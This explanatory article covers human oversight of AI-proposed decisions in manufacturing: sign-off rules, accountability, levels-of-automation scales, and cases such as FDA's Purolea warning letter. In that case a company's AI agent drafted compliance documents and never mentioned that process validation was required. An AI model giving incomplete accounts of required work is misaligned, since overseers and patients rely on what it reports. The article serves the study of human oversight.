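# Human oversight of AI-proposed decisions in production: sign-off, accountability and closed-loop automation

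## Proposals, signatures and control loops in production

Human oversight of AI in production means the arrangements by which people check, approve, change or stop what an AI system proposes to make, sell or adjust. Production covers deciding what to make and when, judging whether a finished product is fit to sell, and running the machines. Many of these decisions need a sign-off, which is a recorded approval by an authorised person. Without it, a schedule, product or repair may not go ahead. The practice is much older than AI. The American rules for making finished medicines date from 1978 and appear in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations) as *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*. They let manufacturers use computers if people check them.

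AI is now used at many points in this system. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing* (2023), a discussion paper from the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has no legal force. It defines AI as any algorithm or model that shows behaviour such as learning, predicting or making decisions. Its examples include scheduling, equipment maintenance, cameras that check labels, and models that adjust a process using live sensor data. Medicines are a convenient place to start because the law specifies in unusual detail who must approve what.

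### Three proposals in an imagined plant

Suppose a plant makes a liquid medicine. The ingredients react in a heated steel vessel called the reactor. A filling line then bottles the liquid, and the bottles go to a warehouse. The plant and its figures are imaginary, but the American rules it works under are real.

On Thursday afternoon the scheduling software reads the order book, ingredient stock, staff rota and each machine's cleaning time. It searches for a sequence that meets the delivery dates with few idle hours, and gives the planner a draft schedule for next week. She moves one job because she knows that a filling machine has been jamming, and leaves the rest unchanged. Work orders reach the shop floor only after she publishes the schedule. Her approval is largely a matter of company procedure, and FDA lists scheduling among the uses for which manufacturers may need to find out whether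 the agency oversees them. A schedule can still break the law. The eCFR rules require a firm to set time limits for each phase of production where appropriate, and to justify and document any departure from them. A plan that leaves half-made liquid in a tank over the weekend may look efficient but exceed such a limit.

A finished drug batch waits in quarantine, a separate part of the warehouse. An AI tool collects its laboratory results, reactor readings and operators' notes, drafts a summary and recommends release. The batch stays in quarantine until someone in the quality unit signs. At a US drug manufacturer, this unit has legal authority to approve or reject procedures and products, and the eCFR's *Production record review* requires it to review and approve all production and control records. (In the EU, a named professional, the Qualified Person, certifies each batch.) Once the reviewer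 signs, the warehouse system changes the batch's status and workers can load it onto a lorry.

People have much less time to decide at the reactor. Sensors measure the mixture's temperature, pressure and composition every few seconds, and a model trained on earlier batches predicts that the reaction would finish sooner at 62 degrees Celsius than at the usual 60, with no loss of purity. In one version of the plant, the operator reads this suggestion and decides whether to enter 62 into the control system. In another, the software enters the figure and the operator sees it change. FDA treats such automatic adjustment as a form of advanced process control, and notes that several drug manufacturers have reported combining this kind of control with AI.

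The automatic version also requires human approval, but it is given months earlier. The quality unit must approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, so it will have approved the range, say 58 to 63 degrees, within which the software may set the temperature. This range is an example of operating limits, the approved conditions and actions within which a system may act alone. The planner and the batch reviewer each approve a particular proposal before it takes effect, whereas people approve the self-adjusting reactor's future actions as a class and may review individual ones afterwards.

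### Why production runs on signatures

Requiring a signature gives the signer the power to stop work. A batch stays in quarantine in the warehouse until someone signs for its release, regardless of what the sales department has promised. That power is of little use if the signer cannot exercise it in practice. *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes a letter in which the FDA told one company that its quality unit was “not able to fully exercise its authority” and that the company must provide both the authority and the resources.

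Signatures also leave a trail. Under eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. An investigator who arrives a year later needs to know whether the signer wrote, read or approved the record. With this trail and the lot number on the bottle, the firm can trace a bad bottle back to the history of its batch, or trace a bad batch forward to the customers who received it and recall it.

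The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires firms to adopt written policies that hold individuals accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures, in order to deter people from falsifying records and signatures. Someone who signs for a test that nobody ran risks a job and perhaps a career. Software has no job or career to lose, so if software alone "approved" a record, there would still be an audit trail but not this deterrent.

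The eCFR rules allow automated equipment to do some work that would otherwise need one person to do it and another to check it, such as calculating a batch's yield. One person must still check that the equipment did the work properly. People must also check a computer system's inputs and outputs for accuracy, and how much and how often they check depends on how complex and reliable the system is.

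### One failed batch: cause, accountability and liability

Suppose a technician skips a calibration of the reactor's thermometer but ticks the box anyway, and the thermometer reads two degrees low. At the usual target of 60 degrees, the error would have been harmless, because the liquid would have been at 62, within the approved range. But the operator has accepted the AI's proposal of 62, so the liquid is at 64, one degree over the limit. An unwanted by-product forms, but in too small an amount for the release test to detect. The reviewer signs for the batch, whose record looks complete, and four months later pharmacies report cloudy bottles.

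Several people helped to cause this, since the batch would have been fine if either the calibration had been done or the target had stayed the same. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts the classic computing case, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person.

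A person who helped cause a harm is not necessarily to blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions: the person helped cause the outcome, knew the possible consequences, and was free to choose otherwise. The technician probably meets all three. The operator could not have known that the thermometer was wrong, and most people would accept that as an excuse.

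Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and it can fall on someone who did nothing to spoil the batch. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum may ask questions and pass judgment, the actor has an enforceable obligation to answer, and sanctions may follow. In the imagined plant, the forum includes FDA inspectors, the company's directors and, if patients sue, their lawyers. The reviewer must answer to them because she signed the approval that let the bottles leave the warehouse, even though she did not heat the vessel. The head of quality may have to answer even if he was on holiday that week. The paper notes that people can also become accountable because of their position in a hierarchy,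 their ability to give explanations or their ability to pay. It may be true that the software's recommendation led to the decision, but no forum can question or punish software.

Liability is the legal obligation to pay or be punished for harm, and it often but not always follows fault. Queensborough Community College's *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*, a teaching text, explains strict liability as liability "without fault", which often applies to products that have caused harm. Under such a rule, the company would owe compensation to a patient whom the cloudy medicine made ill, even if every employee had done nothing wrong. So the technician is the most likely to deserve blame, the reviewer has to explain the release, and the company pays. In a one-person workshop, the same person would do all three, which may be why everyday speech uses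 the single word "responsible" for all of them.

### Opening and closing the loop

The thermometer did so much damage because the reactor runs on a control loop, a cycle of measuring, comparing and acting that repeats for as long as the process runs. If the target is 60 degrees and the thermometer shows 58.5, the controller calculates a gap of 1.5 degrees. A simple controller then moves the steam valve in proportion to the gap. At ten percentage points per degree, it opens the valve by 15 points. A second later it measures again. Real controllers usually also account for how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing.

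This works without anyone having to foresee every disturbance. If an ingredient arrives colder than usual, the next few readings fall and the valve opens further. But the loop depends on its thermometer. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, the loop will hold the liquid two degrees too hot while the screen shows the target temperature.

Control loops that move a steam valve have run without approval for generations, and no one proposes to change that. The AI's proposal concerns a second, outer loop, which chooses the target. For most of industrial history a person closed that outer loop: an engineer looked at results and decided on a new temperature. AI is usually added to the outer loop in one of two ways. In advisory mode, the system displays a recommended setting and an operator must enter it. Engineers often call this open-loop operation, because the software's output cannot reach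 the process unless a person enters it. (Textbooks also use "open loop" more narrowly, for a device that acts without measuring the result, like a toaster on a timer.) In a closed loop, the system measures, decides and acts on the process by itself, then measures again, so the operator no longer enters the setting.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* when each action waits for their approval, and *on the loop* when the system acts while they monitor it and can intervene. Finer scales of automation exist, but managers and regulators tend to use these two phrases. In Smart Industry's *Future of manufacturing still depends on human judgment*, Orla Daly, an executive at the training company Skillsoft, writes that workers in many plants are beginning to move from in the loop to on the loop. She gives no count of such plants, and her company sells the training she recommends,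 so her claim is better read as an informed impression than as a measurement. She also mentions a mixed arrangement in which only AI recommendations above a certain threshold require approval. In the imagined reactor, for example, the software could move the target by up to half a degree on its own, but larger changes would need approval.

Human oversight on the loop only helps if the operator has time to act. Several tonnes of liquid warm up slowly, so an operator who notices a bad temperature target may have some minutes to reverse it. The operator has less time on a filling line that labels hundreds of bottles a minute.

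Approving every action also takes a lot of time. If the model proposes a new target every five minutes, it makes 288 proposals a day. At ten minutes of careful review each, the plant would need 48 hours of review per day. It can have the model make fewer proposals, review each one less thoroughly, or approve the limits once and let the software act within them. Smaller changes of this kind occur elsewhere in the plant. The planner now edits a schedule instead of constructing one. The batch reviewer, who used to piece together the batch's history from its records, may now start from a summary written by somebody else's software.

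Their signatures still carry as much legal weight as before. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, as saying that an expert from the firm's quality unit must review and approve any output of an AI agent "before it can be acted upon". FDA had set much the same condition in April, in a warning letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). Davis was talking about documents and compliance work, and the letter concerned procedures and specifications. It is unclear whether "any output" also includes each new temperature from a control model. A literal reading would rule out the self-adjusting reactor and be hard to reconcile with the older rule that scales checking to a system's reliability.

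Signers have never seen everything they sign for. The EU's Qualified Person may rely on other people's quality systems, but only with continuing assurance that “this reliance is well founded”, according to the rule quoted in ECA Academy's *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* With AI, it is harder to say what that assurance would consist of. In 2023, FDA raised the problem that a model that keeps learning from new data may no longer be the model the quality unit approved. O'Connell also suggests in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape* that as systems become more reliable, they may be harder to manage when a rare but critical flaw slips through.

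According to the National Law Review article, FDA has not yet made clear how much human review is enough. The article also notes that the savings from AI depend on people reviewing less, but the quality staff who would have to review less could be held responsible for a violation.

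## The difference between assistive and autonomous use

In assistive use, the AI proposes and nothing happens until a person decides. FDA's Michael Davis was asking for this when he asked that an expert approve an AI agent's output before anyone acts on it. In autonomous use, the output takes effect unless a person stops it, or takes effect before anyone can. Some systems are hard to place, such as one that publishes a schedule after half an hour if nobody objects. Engineers have drawn up scales for this middle ground since the 1970s, but the scales measure different things, so the same system can look assistive on one and autonomous on another.

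### Ten levels for an undersea robot

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. At the time, most people thought of a system as either automated or not, according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, and the two researchers proposed levels in between. Their table ran to three pages. Later writers usually quote a shortened version, roughly as follows:

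1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
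10. It chooses and acts without regard to the person.

Use is assistive up to level 5 and autonomous from level 6. In the imagined medicine plant, the advisory version of the reactor is at level 4, because the operator reads the suggestion of 62 degrees and types it in. An "accept" button that sent the suggested temperature straight to the controller would make it level 5. The self-adjusting version, in which the operator sees the figure change, is at level 7.

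The scale from 1 to 10 combines three different changes rather than measuring a single quantity. Between levels 2 and 4 the person sees fewer options, at levels 5 and 6 the approval rule changes, and from 7 to 9 the person learns less about what has already happened. An operator with a long veto period at level 6 may therefore have more influence than one at level 4 who sees a single suggestion and has no time to think of another. Critics also complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, though according to the textbook, Sheridan and Verplank never intended it to.

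### Four kinds of work

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale of automation with four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A computer can take over each of these functions to a different degree. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

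The batch release in the imagined plant shows why this helps. The AI tool does nearly all of the gathering and, by writing the summary, much of the analysis. It recommends a choice, but the reviewer makes it. Once she signs, the action is fully automatic. The ten-level scale rates the whole arrangement at about 5. That single number doesn't reflect the fact that the reviewer may never see a reading the tool left out of its summary.

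### Who drives and who takes over

The engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5 in its standard J3016, based on who does each part of the driving, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the system can operate. At level 0 the driver does all the sustained steering and speed control, though the car may sound warnings. A level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a level 2 feature controls both while the driver supervises. From level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is switched on. At level 3 a person must take over if the system requests it. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop but works only under certain conditions, such as in one mapped city, and level 5 removes those conditions.

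No SAE level requires the driver to approve each steering movement, because the car could leave the road before the driver had read the request. A level 2 feature that keeps the car in its lane therefore counts as autonomous use in this section, because it steers unless the driver stops it. SAE classes it as driver support because it assumes the driver is watching, but drivers watch less reliably than SAE assumes. A factory manager who understands "assistance" in the SAE sense may set up a system that acts unless someone stops it, which would be illegal for releasing a medicine.

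### EASA's levels of authority

In a 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) that prepares for later rules, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its own scale on the work of Parasuraman and colleagues. The scale sorts systems by authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The table also includes Level 0, which EASA (2026) listed in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

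| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | No direct interaction |
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts with some independence, while the user can intervene in every action | Partial |
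| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user can override it where safety requires, after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

In EASA's examples, an assistant that suggests one radio frequency, which the pilot confirms or changes, is Level 1B. A system that decides to proceed with an automatic landing is Level 2A if the pilot can still break off the approach. At Level 3A, one operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends a drone's flight when an alert comes in. EASA considers that accountability stays as it is today at Levels 1 and 2, but that it will have to reexamine accountability for Level 3.

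The agency is not quite consistent about how to classify a system that carries out a choice the user has made, like the reactor with an accept button. In one passage it leaves all action at Level 1 to the user, in another it allows automatic action at Level 1, and in a third it puts automatic execution of the user's decision at Level 2A. It says an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level.

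EASA is now working to put these levels into law. In November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The notice covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to bring the framework into the rules for each branch of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August, which adds Level 3 operations where the user is remote or absent. An unsigned online summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes one of the draft's ideas as "delegated oversight", in which a separate automatic system does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do.

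In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority". It warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority where safety is at stake. Read literally, this position would exclude Level 2B. This conflict may stay theoretical for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

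### A test with four questions

A plant manager who wants to know what kind of system she has bought can get most of what these scales offer from four questions:

1. What happens if the person does nothing?
2. Who generates the options?
3. How much time does the person have to intervene?
4. Can anyone undo the action?

A use is assistive if the proposal lapses when the operator does nothing, and autonomous if it takes effect. This is the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the manager can check it by sending the operator home and seeing what the system does. The answers to the other questions show how much influence the operator has in either case.

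The question about options comes from Sheridan and Verplank's levels 2 to 4 and from Parasuraman and colleagues' separation of analysis from choice. A person who can only accept or reject someone else's proposal has less influence than one who wrote the list of options.

The time available has to exceed the time the person needs to notice the action, understand it and respond. Suppose the reactor's operator looks at the screen every ten minutes, needs five minutes to work out why the target moved and one minute to reset it. In the worst case that takes 16 minutes, so if the batch spoils in 12, the operator will sometimes be too late. An alarm can help the operator notice sooner, as at EASA's Level 3A, but then the operator depends on the alarm.

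None of the scales accounts for whether anyone can undo an action. EASA deals with possible harm separately, by setting stricter development requirements for systems whose failure would be more dangerous. A plant manager has to ask directly whether an action can be undone. An operator can reset a temperature target in seconds, but the by-product that formed in the meantime stays in the liquid.

An assistive system can still be dangerous if waiting for approval delays an urgent action, as when an emergency cut-off waits for a signature while a reactor overheats. Autonomous use is easiest to defend where waiting does harm, or where someone can easily reverse a mistake.

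### Four hard cases

Suppose the plant's scheduling software publishes its draft after 30 minutes unless the planner rejects it. This is autonomous use, level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If she doesn't reject the draft, the log looks the same whether she read every line or was at lunch. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she has to start within ten minutes of the draft's arrival. How much a missed check matters depends on how soon work starts. If the draft appears on Thursday and work starts on Monday, she can still change it easily on Friday, but if it covers a shift that starts in 31 minutes, workers may already be cleaning the wrong machine when she sees it. The company could reverse the timer, so that an unapproved draft lapses and the old schedule stands. Some filling lines would then stand idle when the planner is away, which the timer was presumably meant to prevent.

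An inspection system that refers only uncertain cases to people is assistive for those cases and autonomous for the rest. Suppose a camera checks 10,000 bottles a day, passes 9,700 and sends 300 to an inspector. The inspector decides on the 300, while the 9,700 go straight to the warehouse without anyone able to intervene. If 20 bottles are defective and the camera passes five of them, even a perfect inspector can't catch those five, because she never sees them. EASA gives a system the highest level it reaches at its full capability. This one would be at Level 3, because Level 2 requires that the user be able to intervene in every decision.

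The inspector could also check 200 of the passed bottles at random. With five defects among 9,700, she would find one on about one day in ten. Over some months, the plant could get a fair estimate of how often the camera passes a defective bottle, but nearly all of the defective bottles would still reach customers.

An assistant that proposes only one option is still assistive if nothing happens until the person decides, as EASA says in its radio example. The weakness is that the software chooses which option the person sees. Suppose three sequences would meet next week's delivery dates, and the software shows the planner the one with the fewest idle hours. She can reject it if it looks wrong, but she may not know that another sequence would add one idle hour and spare the night shift a difficult cleaning job. Her approval therefore protects the plant much better against visibly bad schedules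 than against mediocre ones. If she has the time and skill, she can build her own schedule as an alternative.

The planner who accepts every proposal is the hardest case, because nothing in the design distinguishes her from a careful one. She may accept every proposal because they are all right. If each weekly draft has a 1% chance of containing something she ought to change, a careful planner has about a 60% chance of going 50 weeks without making a change. If the weekly chance is 20%, that probability falls to about one in 70,000, so a planner who changes nothing is almost certainly not checking. Her acceptance rate therefore means little without a separate estimate of how often the drafts are wrong. The use is assistive either way, since the draft would still lapse if she did nothing. But if she approves drafts without reading them, the plant gets the same schedules it would get from software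 that published them by itself.

### Is a system assistive because a human decides?

A manager may defend any of these arrangements by saying that the system is only assistive, because a human decides. The argument has three premises: no output takes effect until a person approves it, a person who approves an output has made the decision, and if a person has made the decision, the AI has only assisted.

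Whether outputs wait for approval is a factual question, but people often get it wrong about their own systems. The self-publishing schedule fails this test, as does the camera for 97% of its bottles. A system set to approve small changes automatically would also fail, even if its manual describes a human approval step.

Approving a proposal may not amount to deciding. Someone who decides has at least two options and some reason for preferring one. The operator who faces 288 temperature proposals a day cannot have her own reason for each approval. Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions.

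A hospital director who signs a budget that other people drew up, without checking most of the figures, still seems to have decided to adopt it, so one could object that this sets the bar too high. But her decision is largely to trust her finance department. Similarly, an operator who approves everything has made one decision, to rely on the model, and applied it 288 times. That may be reasonable if the operator has good evidence about the model. Clicking "approve" does not count as verification, though, by the similar standard that EASA's 2026 conference paper applies to software tools. Under that standard, a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output in safety-related work without such checks.

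The last premise, that the AI merely assists wherever a person decides, is true of formal authority, since the reviewer can refuse the batch and the software cannot overrule her. But it is often false of influence. If the tool gathered the facts, left some out and recommended release, she may decide freely and still reach the answer that its summary made likely. Instruments such as thermometers also leave out information, but the reviewer knows what they measure, and they do not recommend releasing the batch.

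The label depends only on the premise about waiting for approval. A manager who also claims that people control the outcome needs the other two premises as well, and needs evidence for them from how people use the system.

### What happens after installation

All of these scales classify a system by its design. SAE assigns a level according to what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and EASA's level stays fixed through the system's life even if the user's role varies during operation. Classifying by design makes sense because a regulator has to approve an aircraft before anyone flies it, and can't change its level whenever a pilot is less alert.

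But use can change while the design stays the same. In her first month the planner may check every job, and by the second year only the delivery dates. Replying to Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that existing models of levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. This was a judgement about the models, made in a discussion of the research literature, and does not measure how often labels mislead. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing number of jobs that gave operators very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

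The planner's right to refuse a draft schedule has value even if she never uses it. If the drafts suddenly get worse, perhaps because a supplier has updated the software, she can start rejecting them the same afternoon, without asking an engineer to change anything. If she is ill, no new schedule goes out until someone with authority looks at it. Colleagues on the shop floor who spot a mistake know whom to tell, and she can act on what they say. The people who build the software also have some reason to explain its drafts if a customer can reject them.

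Assistive use does require that the planner be realistically able to reject a draft. EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and the same question is useful here. If rejecting Thursday's draft means building a schedule by hand before five o'clock, and the planner last did that three years ago, she will probably accept drafts she would once have sent back.

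## What a signature attests when AI drafts the certificate

A planner who approves a bad schedule answers mainly to her own company, but someone who signs for a batch of medicine or a repaired aircraft also makes a legally defined statement that people outside the company rely on. American and European rules let signers rely on other people for much of their evidence, under conditions that regulators wrote with laboratories, suppliers and mechanics in mind. AI now writes some of the documents that contain this evidence.

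### The American quality unit

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019) gives the quality unit authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and in-process material as well as finished drugs. The unit reviews production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that any errors were fully investigated. Its duties also cover drugs that another company makes for the firm under contract.

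When the reviewer in the imagined medicine plant signs for a batch, she declares that the quality unit has reviewed the batch's records and found them to comply with the firm's approved procedures. She isn't claiming to have watched anyone weigh the ingredients or read the thermometer.

The rules on ingredients show how far a signer may rely on a supplier's tests. eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures* requires each lot to stay out of use until it has been sampled, tested or examined and the quality unit has released it. A firm may accept a supplier's certificate of analysis, which reports the supplier's own test results, in place of most of its own tests. It must still run at least one test of the ingredient's identity and check from time to time that the supplier's analyses are reliable. A plant that buys glycerin can therefore accept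 the supplier's figure for its purity, but must confirm for itself that the drum contains glycerin. In Panama in 2006, scores of people died after taking cough syrup made with a toxic solvent that traders had labelled as glycerin.

A firm that ignores these rules risks having its drugs classed as "adulterated", even if nothing is chemically wrong with them. FDA can then ask a court to seize the drugs or stop production. The signer risks her job. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges against managers who had the power to prevent a violation, without proving that they knew about it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Park* (1975), though prosecutors rarely bring such charges.

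### The Qualified Person

American law gives the duty to a unit, but EU law gives it to a named individual, the Qualified Person. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, this person ensures that the manufacturer made and checked each batch in line with national law, good manufacturing practice (GMP) and the marketing authorisation, the licence for that medicine.

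The European Commission's guideline on how to do this, *Annex 16* (2015), separates what the Qualified Person must ensure personally from what they may delegate. The personal list is short and administrative: the manufacturing licence must permit the certification, any extra national duties must be met, and the certificate must be entered in a register. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, the other list has 21 items. It covers most of what a patient would care about, such as whether the starting materials comply and whether the supply chain is known. The Qualified Person must ensure these things too, but other people may do the work.

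Reliance must be "well founded", which is partly a matter of paperwork. *QP Declaration* describes how a Qualified Person may accept an outside auditor's report on a factory, with a written final assessment and approval of the report. According to GMP-Verlag's *EMA*, signers may work from another location if the national authority accepts it.

How far a Qualified Person may rely on system controls also depends on how much reason there is for doubt. At a forum in Dublin, someone asked the Irish medicines regulator how Qualified Persons should weigh those controls against first-hand evidence when a factory has unresolved critical findings. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Question & Answers*, replied that each case would differ, but suggested closer review of batch documents, regular meetings and perhaps placing a person in the plant.

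*Unexpected deviation* reports that Annex 16 lets a Qualified Person certify a batch after an unexpected deviation from the approved process, if the batch still meets its registered specifications. O'Sullivan adds that the investigation may still be open, as long as the firm knew enough to assess the effect on the batch and documented that assessment before certification. The Qualified Person is therefore vouching for somebody's understanding of what went wrong, and firms now ask AI to draft written explanations of this kind.

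Under the current EU directive, member states can suspend a Qualified Person as soon as they open disciplinary proceedings, and national laws add their own penalties. Neary (2026) reports in *General Regulatory Update* that the EU plans to repeal this directive and apply new legislation from 2028. In *The European Qualified Person*, Stassen (2025) reviews how AI could help signers spot anomalies and trends, and concludes that it cannot currently replace their scientific judgment or legal accountability.

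### Releasing an aircraft after maintenance

When a mechanic replaces a hydraulic pump on an airliner, the American maintenance rules, 14 CFR Part 43, require the aircraft's record to describe the work and give its completion date, the signer's certificate number, and the name of whoever did the work if someone else signs. The signer approves the aircraft for return to service only with respect to that work, so signing for the pump does not cover the brakes.

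The American rules also allow an unlicensed helper to fit the pump, but only if the supervising mechanic personally observes the work as much as necessary and is available in person for questions. Mechanics generally may not approve a type of work they have never satisfactorily done themselves, whereas no comparable rule requires a Qualified Person to have run a reactor.

Under EASA's Part-145, which governs maintenance companies in Europe, an authorised employee signs a certificate of release to service on the company's behalf. Before signing, the employee must verify that the company properly carried out all the maintenance ordered, using the right technical data, and must know of no defect that would endanger the flight. Verification can include reading mechanics' signed task cards and accepting a release certificate for the new pump from its manufacturer. After a critical task, the company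 must also check for errors, for example by having a second person inspect the work.

Individuals face the penalties here as well. An American mechanic who makes an intentionally false entry can lose his certificate. In Europe, authorities can suspend or revoke a licence if the holder signed without verifying that the maintenance had been done. By that wording, a signer who never checked is at fault even if the mechanic did the work correctly.

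Suppose AI drafts the pump entry from the mechanic's spoken notes and adds that he tightened the bolts to the torque given in the manual, though he never mentioned it. If he signs the entry himself, he'll probably notice the addition. But a Qualified Person in another country who reads a similar addition about a batch has no memory of the work to check it against.

### The Purolea case

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan, including one labelled as relief for shingles and another for genital herpes. FDA inspected it from 28 to 30 October 2025. According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2 April 2026), investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that exposed production directly to the outdoors. The company had released products without testing them for microbes. It had also accepted suppliers' certificates of analysis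 without establishing whether the suppliers' tests were reliable.

The company told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. It had used them to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A specification sets out the properties a product must have, such as its strength and purity, and a master record contains the instructions from which staff prepare the record of each batch. A reviewer checks batches against these documents, so if the master record is wrong, she can compare a bad batch with it line by line and find that everything matches.

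Purolea's quality unit should have caught mistakes in the documents before anyone used them, and FDA cited its failure to review them as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c). The unit also failed to ensure that the company established or followed procedures, that anyone reviewed batch records before release, and that production controls were adequate.

FDA then found that Purolea had sold its products without process validation, that is, without gathering evidence that its process consistently yielded products that met their specifications. The company said it hadn't known validation was required because its AI agent never told it. FDA cited this as an example of overreliance on AI.

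Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumed and used AI for such work, FDA required an authorised person from its quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation. The company also had to explain how it would verify the products still on sale and promise to notify FDA before restarting. FDA advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, gave it 15 working days to reply, and warned that it might otherwise face seizure or an injunction.

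If a competent reviewer at Purolea had checked every output, they would probably have caught errors in the specifications and procedures the AI drafted. But they could still have missed the lack of validation, because the AI hadn't produced a document about it. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know independently what should be there. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thought that nobody at the company knew enough about manufacturing rules to recognise when the AI was wrong. She didn't think FDA objected to drafting documents with AI.

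Another lawyer, James Boiani, described the case to BioSpace as “a traditional action where AI is heavily involved”. FDA has often cited firms whose quality units failed to oversee production. If Purolea had copied its procedures from a website and never checked them, the violations would have been much the same. But Boiani did see a different cause, in that the company had replaced people with software.

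The violations were ordinary, but the remedy may be less ordinary. Lawyers writing in National Law Review consider the demand for review of "any output or recommendations" the most consequential statement in the letter. However, the letter is addressed to one company and cannot create a new rule for the industry.

FDA also did not ask whether Purolea had tested the AI tool itself. Vernessa Pollard, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told BioSpace that FDA expects companies to validate such software for each use, and that she expects more detailed guidance within a year or two. Until then, a firm can take the Purolea letter to mean that it needs careful readers and still be unsure how much it must know about the software.

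### A missing record at Boeing

People working without AI also leave gaps in records. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Everyone survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to stop the plug sliding upwards were missing before the flight.

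Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so a repair team could reach damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection after the plug was closed, but investigators found no record. As far as the paperwork showed, nobody had opened the plug, so nobody had to inspect it or sign for the bolts. Boeing delivered the aircraft at the end of October. In 2025, the NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the removal process consistently.

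This was a factory record, so the maintenance rules described above did not apply to it. But it shows a weakness of any system in which people sign for the jobs on file. Everyone who signed the aircraft's other records could have told the truth, and the file would still have been incomplete. If AI had summarised those records for a final reviewer, the summary would probably have been tidy and accurate, with no mention of the plug. A more capable tool might have compared the rivet repair with the drawings and flagged that the repair was impossible with the plug shut. One accident can't show how often human records have gaps like this, but it is reason enough not to assume they are complete.

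### Europe's draft rules for AI

European regulators have tried to specify in advance which AI systems may be used in making medicines. In July 2025, they published a six-page draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, for comment until October. PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside the EU, worked on the draft with the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

The draft would allow only static and deterministic models in critical uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model no longer learns once it is in use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. The camera that sorts bottles in the imagined plant could meet both conditions. A large language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it isn't deterministic even if its developer has stopped it from learning. A firm could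 reduce the randomness by changing a setting, but the draft separately excludes generative AI and language models from critical uses.

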